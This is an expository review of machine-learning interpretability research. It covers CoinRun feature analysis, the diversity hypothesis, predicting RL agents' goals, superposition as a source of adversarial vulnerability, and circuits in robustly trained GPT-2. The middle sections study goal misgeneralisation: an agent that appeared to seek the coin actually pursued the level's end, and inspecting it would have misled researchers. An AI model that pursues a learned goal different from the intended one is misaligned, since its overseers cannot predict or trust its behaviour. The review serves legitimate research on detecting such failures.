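1. Collect a few thousand images from the game and record the activations $a$ in the third of the network's five convolutional layers.
2. Calculate each activation's contribution to the critic's output $F$ with integrated gradients, $a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(ta)\,dt$, where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$.
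3. Use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries, to reduce the contributions to a few directions.
4. For each direction, find the image patches that activate it most strongly, and label it by hand.

The labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". To check the buzzsaw label, the researchers edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the direction with that label. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. The label therefore described the direction's effect well, but the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, because making them invisible raised the figure to 32.20%.

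### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found interpretable features mainly in this one layer, which locates objects, and CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level.

To test it, Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how interpretable eight features of each network were, without being told how many levels it was trained on. The table shows the average across networks and judges for each number of levels.

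| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels. The overall trend is clear, but between 100 and 1,000 training levels the networks got better at unseen levels without becoming easier to interpret. The judgements are also noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the critic's output, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis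 "highly unproven".

The evidence is better for the "only if" direction, that interpretable features require diversity. A network trained on few levels can memorise them instead of learning to recognise objects. One network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time remained in each level from irrelevant background objects. Such memorisation can be mistaken for general skill. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several but learned almost nothing about levels in general.

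The other layers of the main network also fit this pattern. CoinRun has only a few visual patterns and simple rules, and the features in the earliest and latest layers were hard to interpret. This is weaker evidence than the table, because those layers differ from the third layer in other ways besides the diversity of what they process.

The "if" direction, that diversity produces interpretable features, is weaker. Hilton and colleagues do not expect it to hold strictly, because a network need not represent anything irrelevant to its task. They also tried to make the game's graphics more diverse by generating new sprites and adding noise, hoping that gradient ascent on the pixels would then produce recognisable pictures of what a feature detects. It still produced only clouds of colour. They suspect the added variety did not matter because the agent could still play well by recognising a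 few small patterns of pixels.

That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If researchers decide that training was diverse enough only after they find interpretable features, no result can contradict the hypothesis. A fair test would fix a measure of relevant diversity in advance. Clear object features in a network trained on few levels would then be evidence against the "only if" part of the hypothesis, and Hilton and colleagues wonder whether very large models might provide such a case. Unreadable features after training on sufficiently diverse, relevant objects would be evidence against the "if" part. Nobody seems to have published such a direct test since 2020.

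### Would inspection have revealed the wrong goal?

Someone who inspected the agent before the coin moved would have found a coin feature that raised the critic's estimate of success. The natural conclusion is that the agent was trying to get the coin. But when the researchers who had moved the coin tried this same published network in their modified game, it ignored the coin too, unless it happened to run into it. (The network had trained on a slightly different version of the game.)

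Hilton and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give nearly the same output on ordinary levels, so a positive score for the coin is little help in predicting what would happen if the coin appeared elsewhere. This was a good reason to separate the coin from the wall, as the later experiment did.

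After finding the failure, Langosco and colleagues examined their agent's critic. Across 950 images, its output was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but did not rule out that the coin mattered.

A correct interpretation of the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour, because the critic had learned to value the end wall while the actor simply moved right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

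Editing the network might have been more informative. If engineers removed the coin direction and the agent still finished ordinary levels, they would have reason to doubt that it was aiming for the coin, without having to build new levels. That result would not be conclusive either, because a network can detect the same object in several ways, as this one did with buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues made such edits only for hazards.

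### Predicting goals from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training, without examining the agent's internals. They trained 298 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, some in two stages with a different object in each. They then put two objects in a maze and tested which one each agent went to.

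The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In tests on agents trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs of objects. Agents also kept some of what they had learned to value in the first stage.

Their model gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its score to a fixed level $c$. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

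$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{c - \phi \cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi,$$

where $w$ holds the values and $\phi$ marks the features of the training object with ones.

Suppose $c = 4$ and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the ring already scores 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring. The red ring now scores 4 and the red cross scores 5. Under this model, the agent would choose the cross about 73% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only rings.

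The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

These results come from one network design and one type of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of objects, so different features may dominate in other settings. Shape generally mattered more than colour here, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a maze where they trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

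## Overlapping features as a cause of adversarial vulnerability

Most of the explanations of adversarial examples so far have focused on the data, from which a classifier learns fragile patterns because they help it predict the label. Another explanation focuses on how the network represents features. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so an attacker may be able to change one feature by slightly changing many others. This arrangement, called superposition, also makes individual neurons hard to interpret. If it were the main cause of adversarial examples, research on robustness and research on interpretability would largely share a goal.

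### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on invented data to see when superposition occurs. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover it:

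$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The network uses it to write the feature into $h$ and to read it back out. Training lowers the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important.

With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

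Overlap can reduce a network's errors, as an example with two features in one dimension shows. Suppose the network stores $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reads the features back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. The input (0.8, 0) gives $h = 0.8$, and the network recovers it perfectly. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives $h = 0.3$, and the network wrongly returns (0.3, 0). If each feature is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active and cause an error in one input in 10,000, whereas ignoring one of the features would cause an error in one input in 100. Elhage and colleagues call such opposite directions an antipodal pair.

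The ReLU is essential because it turns the false reading of −0.8 for the second feature into zero. Without it, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. A negative bias $b$ can cancel small positive errors. For example, neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, so a fully active feature adds 0.31 to its neighbour's reading.

### A feature's reading under attack

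Suppose a layer represents feature $i$ with strength $a_i$ along a direction $v_i$ of length 1, so that $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read feature $j$, the next layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$. Since $v_j^\top v_j = 1$, the result is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is the interference from the other features. It is zero if their directions are all at right angles to $v_j$, and small on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive. An attacker can choose an input that activates many of them at once.

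Take a layer with 100 dimensions and 101 features. Give 100 of the features one neuron each, and store the last one, the target, by spreading it evenly over all the neurons with a weight of 0.1 on each. The target's direction has length $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$ and overlaps each of the other features by 0.1. Its reading is

$$a_0 + 0.1\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{100}).$$

If an ordinary input activates three of the other features at 0.5, the interference is only 0.15.

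An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.1 can change the target's reading by 0.1 if the features don't overlap, and by $0.1 + 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.1$, or eleven times as much, if they do.

If the attacker instead has a total Euclidean budget of 1, the best attack without overlap moves only the target feature and changes its reading by 1. With overlap, the best attack follows the vector $(1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$, moving the target by about 0.71 and each other feature by about 0.07. The reading changes by the length of that vector, $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.01} = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

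The two attacks are about equally large overall, since moving 101 features by 0.1 each has a Euclidean length of 1.005. Overlap matters much more in the first case because the limit on each feature stops the attacker from concentrating on the target, and the other features provide a way around that limit. If the overlaps are $c_i$ and the budget is ε, the largest possible changes are

$$\varepsilon\Big(1 + \sum_i |c_i|\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \sum_i c_i^2}.$$

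In an antipodal pair, the target feature overlaps with only one other feature, and the overlap is −1. A Euclidean budget of 1 again allows a change of $\sqrt{2}$, but a limit of 0.1 per feature allows only 0.2 instead of 1.1. Two arrangements can therefore be equally vulnerable to one kind of attack but differ greatly in their vulnerability to another, so any estimate of the harm done by superposition depends on which perturbations are allowed.

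These calculations leave out the ReLU and assume the attacker can set each feature directly. An attacker who changes pixels can produce only the combinations of features that arise from some image.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's Euclidean length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The second formula above may explain why. They define a feature's dimensionality as its share of the dimension it occupies, which for directions of length 1 is $1/(1 + \sum_i c_i^2)$. The square of the largest change in the reading is $\varepsilon^2$ divided by this share, so halving the share doubles the largest squared error an attacker can cause.

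More data would not fix this vulnerability, because superposition remains the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. Adversarial training reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varied the sparsity to change the amount of superposition, and again found that vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. There was one clear dip in this rise, at the point where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip.

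Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that the bias should work against their result, because sparser inputs give an attack fewer routes through the ReLUs. Their second experiment is stronger evidence because it compares networks at the same sparsity levels. They trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice the average overlap of the robust one.

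The robust networks were also often harder to attack than their remaining superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others. The antipodal pair and the target with 100 neighbours, for example, differ in vulnerability when the attack is limited on each feature.

In a real image classifier, they could test only how robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition. They took versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of Euclidean length 0, 1, 3 and 5. They then trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct each network's activations from 8, 16 or 32 active entries. More robust networks had lower reconstruction error. They take this as a sign of less superposition, since an autoencoder has more to model when a network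 packs in more features.

The lower error may have another explanation, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. A robust network may ignore much of the fine detail in an image. Its activations would then vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features behind them overlap.

They also counted how many autoencoder entries were active for clean and attacked images, using the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and projected gradient descent:

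| Part of the network | Clean | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The jump in the last stage fits the idea that a strong attack slightly activates many features and that the interference builds up from layer to layer. However, attacked images also produce activations unlike those an autoencoder normally trains on, and it may need more entries to describe them for that reason alone.

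### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) derived the best perturbation from the feature directions, since counting features does not show which perturbation will succeed. Their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first circulated as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their toy task, each input contains some evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and gives class $c$ the score $w_c^\top h$. Because the correct class follows from a known rule, the researchers could recompute it after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct class did not.

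Suppose the attacker wants class $t$ to overtake class $s$. A perturbation δ changes the difference between their scores by $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. For a given Euclidean length, this is largest when δ points along

$$W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to its direction's overlap with $w_t - w_s$. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 follows (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the overlap is zero and the attack does not change its evidence. If class 3 has the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the overlap is $-\sqrt{2}$ and the attack strongly reduces its evidence. The network fits three classes into two dimensions in both cases, so the degree of compression alone does not determine the attack.

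Projected gradient descent found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction as predicted. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at a right angle. The perturbations' similarity to the predicted direction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

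This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, the gradient of the difference between the two scores equals the predicted vector whatever the weights are, so a gradient attack would find that vector even if all the class directions were at right angles. The match shows that the formula describes the attack, but not that overlap makes the attack succeed.

The experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. The table shows accuracy under attack as the number of classes per dimension rises:

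| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The errors at one class per dimension presumably come from inputs that the network already misclassified or whose correct answer the perturbation changed. With five dimensions, doubling the number of classes lowered accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, so a network can have some superposition without being very vulnerable.

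### Transfer between networks

Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves every overlap unchanged. Two networks that differ only by such a rotation therefore have the same best attack, which could explain why adversarial examples made for one network often work on another.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which classes tended to appear together in the training data. When the classes were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When all the classes were linked in a ring, so that neighbours often appeared together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred. In networks with six classes and two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' overlaps was 0.18 for independent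 classes, 0.47 for linked pairs and 0.92 for the ring.

Linking the classes also changes the inputs, which might itself make attacks easier or harder to transfer. Comparing pairs of networks trained on the same data, some pairs with similar feature arrangements and some without, would separate this effect from that of the arrangements.

Adversarial examples could also transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features, as the 2019 experiments suggested. Under both explanations, transfer should be more common between networks trained on similar data, so transfer alone cannot distinguish between them.

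### Overlap in image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final classification. An attack that changes the classification from "truck" to "car" also changes the scores of the other classes. In one example, it raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions and correlated their predictions with the actual changes in the scores. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have raised the correlation automatically.

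The table shows these correlations for CIFAR-10 alongside the networks' accuracy, which was measured in a separate test. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 2 grey levels, and the corruptions included blur, noise and simulated weather.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation | No attack | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
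| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects well when the layer is narrow. This is partly due to geometry, because in a two-dimensional layer any push towards one class and away from another largely determines the effect on the other eight.

The last column is a problem for the claim that these overlaps cause the vulnerability. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the toy network resisted every attack, but the vision transformer was only 13.8% accurate under attack. That was about 15% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with about 20% for the network with two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that a general loss of capacity does not explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on corrupted images rose with ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack did not. That inference is fair, but the figures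 also show that reducing overlap in the final layer barely improved robustness. Overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment did not control, could still contribute to the vulnerability.

Such overlaps can also arise without a narrow layer, because weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, can make a network use only a few of its dimensions. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

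A preliminary experiment with sparse autoencoders also helps to interpret the counts from ResNet18. Stevinson and colleagues replaced a CLIP model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. If the autoencoder had failed to capture the attack, the model should have recovered its accuracy. But it classified only 1% to 2% of attacked images correctly at three of the layers tested, and 11% at the last. The autoencoder's active entries therefore carry most of what makes the attack work, at least in that model.

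### Which features adversarial training drops

Gorton and Lewis did not explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. A feature counted as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01.

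With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four sparsity levels tested. With ordinary training, it dropped none at the two highest levels.

Much of this outcome follows from the chosen amplitudes. At the highest sparsity, 0.90, the program that generates the data keeps only random values above 0.90, so an average input has three large active features, each between 5.4 and 6, and seven small ones, each between 0.18 and 0.2. This gives the average input a length of about 9.4, and the attack budget is a tenth of that, or 0.94.

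The seven small features have a combined length of about 0.5, so an attacker could erase all of them with roughly half the budget. The attacker could instead make about 22 absent small features look fully present, but could change a large feature by at most about a sixth of its value. Under such an attack, the input contains little information about which small features were really there, so the network gains little in training by continuing to represent them.

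The small features also matter about 900 times less to the squared error than the large ones, because $(6.0/0.2)^2 = 900$. This cannot be the whole explanation, since ordinary training kept all the small features at the two highest sparsity levels. The attack changed the outcome, but in a setting where it could easily overwhelm the small features and barely affect the large ones.

Elimadi acknowledges that these groups only approximate the 2019 definition, which concerns features that predict a label. The toy network has no labels, and each small feature is independent of the others. The experiment therefore shows only that adversarial training drops features that are small compared with the attack. It does not test patterns that are weak individually but very useful together, such as a faint shift in thousands of pixels.

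In another of Elimadi's experiments, adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training did, even though all 100 features had the same distribution. This makes the role of non-robust features less clear, because a network can drop features under attack even when no group of them is non-robust by design. Elimadi chose sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90 because the effect appeared consistently in that range. At 0.70 and below, both kinds of training dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept all of them.

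Varying the amplitudes gradually would be a better test. If the networks dropped a feature whenever the attack budget exceeded some multiple of its amplitude, amplitude would explain the result. Giving all the features the same amplitude but different overlaps would show whether interference has an effect of its own.

### Robust networks with more features

If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction and found that the number of features sometimes rises with adversarial training.

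They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and compute each entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. They then calculate the entropy of these shares and the number of effective features:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}.$$

If four entries have equal shares of the activation, $F = 4$. If one entry has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons $N$ gives the researchers' measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. In toy networks, estimates based on autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights.

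They then trained networks adversarially on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The change also depended on the size of the network. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every digit task, while networks with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

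In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers ended up with up to four times as many. The late layers showed no such gain when the network was a quarter of its usual width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes more robust by adding features, while a network short of capacity has to lose some. If so, a wide enough network might become robust without losing abilities.

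Some results do not fit this account neatly. On several tasks with three classes, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting value. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### Four ways to measure superposition

The disagreement is partly about measurement. The toy experiments of Gorton and Lewis and Elimadi add up the squared lengths of the feature directions and divide by the number of dimensions. This is roughly the number of stored features per dimension, but it requires knowing the true features. The other three measures work on image classifiers:

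| Study | Measure | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Autoencoder error with a fixed number of active entries | Activations are harder to describe with a few entries |
| Bereska and colleagues | Entropy of the autoencoder's activations | Activity spreads more evenly over more entries |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Average overlap between class directions | Classes interfere more in the final layer |

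The first two can move in opposite directions. Suppose every image activates 20 features in network A, drawn evenly from a pool of 100, and 8 features in network B, drawn evenly from a pool of 400. An autoencoder limited to 8 active entries can describe every image in B but must omit 12 features for each image in A, so A appears to have more superposition. But $F$ is 100 for A and 400 for B, so B appears to have more by entropy. If adversarial training turned networks like A into networks like B, both studies' measurements would be correct.

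Neither measure accounts for the angles between features. Two equally active features give $F = 2$ whether their directions are at right angles or nearly parallel. More features also do not necessarily make a model more vulnerable. Suppose the target in the 100-neighbour example instead had 200 neighbours in a wider layer, each overlapping it by 0.05. The worst change would still be 1.1 under a limit of 0.1 per feature, and it would fall from 1.41 to 1.22 under a Euclidean budget of 1.

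Bereska and colleagues also report the changes relative to the same network without adversarial training. A layer that doubled its effective features could have gone from 0.3 features per neuron to 0.6, which is still not superposition by their definition. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that robust networks always have fewer features, but weaker evidence against the idea that overlap causes vulnerability.

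How the autoencoders were trained could also matter. Gorton and Lewis first rescaled each network's activations because these differed between networks. Bereska and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty throughout. If one network has larger activations than another, that penalty is weaker relative to them and lets more entries become active. Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ for comparisons rather than as a literal count, but this problem would affect comparisons too.

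The tasks differ too. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so by Bereska and colleagues' account, a ResNet18 should be more likely to lose features on ImageNet, where Gorton and Lewis studied it, than on CIFAR-10. The toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions are also short of capacity. Applying both measures to the same networks, and measuring the angles between their autoencoder entries, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

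### Other causes of adversarial examples

Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The toy networks support the first claim, and the invented classifier that averages 3,072 pixel values supports the second. That classifier uses a single feature, so no features overlap, yet changing each value by one grey level is enough to make it misclassify an image.

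That classifier fails because the attacker really changes the pattern it relies on. In an attack on superposition, the attacker produces a false reading of a feature by activating others that overlap with it. Rearranging the network's internal directions could prevent the false reading, but it would not help a classifier that depends on a pattern that tiny changes can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on how the network represents it. This can be true only of features that are not already fragile in the image.

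One cause of vulnerability can also mask another, because an attacker uses whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. Suppose an attack that exploits interference between features requires a change of 1 grey level, and an attack that exploits a fragile pattern requires 2. Removing the interference would double the change an attacker needs, but the network would still be easy to fool. If the two numbers were swapped, removing the interference would not improve robustness at all, even though the interference alone was enough to cause failures.

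This may be why widening the last layer of the vision transformers barely helped. To find out how much superposition contributes to a real network's adversarial vulnerability, researchers would have to reduce it throughout the network, keep the training data and accuracy the same, and measure how much larger a successful attack has to be.

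## Does robust training make a language model's circuits simpler?

Adversarial training may not make a model's computations easier to follow even if it reduces superposition, because a behaviour could still depend on thousands of connections between cleanly separated features. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* by comparing circuits in standard and robust versions of one language model.

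### The name task and its circuit

The model was GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and dates from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and success is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model on over 100,000 such sentences and found that the average difference was 3.56 and that the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

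Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 Small does this with a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat. At the end of the sentence, other heads use this information to make the "name mover" heads attend less to both Johns. The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

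The full circuit is more complicated. Two of its heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to, and others are backups that take over when the name movers stop working. Because of these backups, removing all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

### Patching and faithfulness

Researchers find such heads by activation patching:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
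2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, for example one with different names.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one from the corrupted run, and measure how much the logit difference falls.

Researchers test a whole circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced them with average activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Their circuit then had a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

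Elimadi measured faithfulness with the ratio introduced earlier, but the zero point was the model's behaviour on corrupted prompts instead of a model with everything averaged out:

$$F = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})},$$

where $Y$ is the average logit difference. The corrupted prompts swap the two names, so the model should now prefer the other name about as strongly. If $Y$ is 3.5 for clean prompts and −3.5 for corrupted ones, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.3/7 = 0.9. A circuit with no preference between the names scores 0.5, not 0.

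On this scale, a circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference would score about 0.94, so percentages from different papers can't be compared directly. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that affect such scores, including which values to patch in and whether to patch whole components or single connections. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way.

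### Training a robust copy

An attacker can change a pixel by 1%, but not a word. Language models first convert each word or word fragment (a token) into a vector called an embedding, however, and an attacker with access to the model can change that vector slightly. Elimadi used projected gradient descent with ten steps to find harmful changes to the embeddings. The limit on each token's change was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length. Training then minimised a mixture of the ordinary and the attacked loss:

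$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2 \text{ or } 0.5.$$

This gave six adversarially trained models. Elimadi started these and a standard model from the published GPT-2 Small, and trained all seven further on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. Elimadi had first tried training from scratch, but the standard model trained that way chose the right name only 55.4% of the time, so there was hardly any behaviour to explain.

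Before the comparison, the models had to pass two checks: they still had to do the name task, and their robustness had to be real. All of them did the task, with accuracies between 99.4% and 99.6%. Because some models resist only weak attacks, Elimadi tested robustness by comparing a one-step attack with the stronger ten-step attack. Four of the six adversarially trained models did nearly as well against the ten-step attack as against the weaker one. In the most robust of these four, the ten-step attack raised the loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 in the standard model. The main comparison is between these two models.

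### Simpler activations

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering the same late layer of each model. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 12,288 entries, with about 32 active per token. The reconstruction error was 1.1601 for the standard model and 1.1293 for the robust one, which is 2.65% lower. The difference is small but consistent, since the ranges from three training runs of each autoencoder did not overlap.

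Robust image classifiers also had lower reconstruction error, possibly because their activations vary in fewer ways. Elimadi found some support for this explanation in language models, without using an autoencoder. The more robust the model was, the more the variation in its activations was concentrated in a few directions.

The robust model also used fewer dictionary entries on the name task. At the names and the final word, 1,196 of its entries were active on at least one prompt, compared with 1,612 in the standard model. A researcher would have to inspect 276 entries in the robust model to account for 90% of the estimated influence on the answer, and 343 in the standard one. However, the influence was not more concentrated in the robust model, because 276 is a slightly larger share of its active entries (23.1%) than 343 is of the standard model's (21.3%).

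### How circuit size depends on the faithfulness demanded

To measure circuits, Elimadi treated the model as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (layers that process each position separately), with 32,491 connections, or edges. An algorithm estimated each edge's importance from gradients. Elimadi then kept the most important edges, patched the others with activations from the corrupted prompts, and recorded the smallest circuit that reached each level of faithfulness. The second pair of models in the table was trained on FineWeb, a different collection of web text.

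| Faithfulness demanded | Standard | Robust | Standard, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

In the main pair, the standard model has the smaller circuit at 70%, but the robust model has the smaller one at 90% and 95%. The 70% result is less reliable because the FineWeb pair reverses it and because Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a faithful circuit. At 90% and 95%, all four models that passed both checks needed fewer edges than the standard model. These comparisons are weaker confirmation than four separate experiments would be, because they all use the same standard model and the same 200 prompts.

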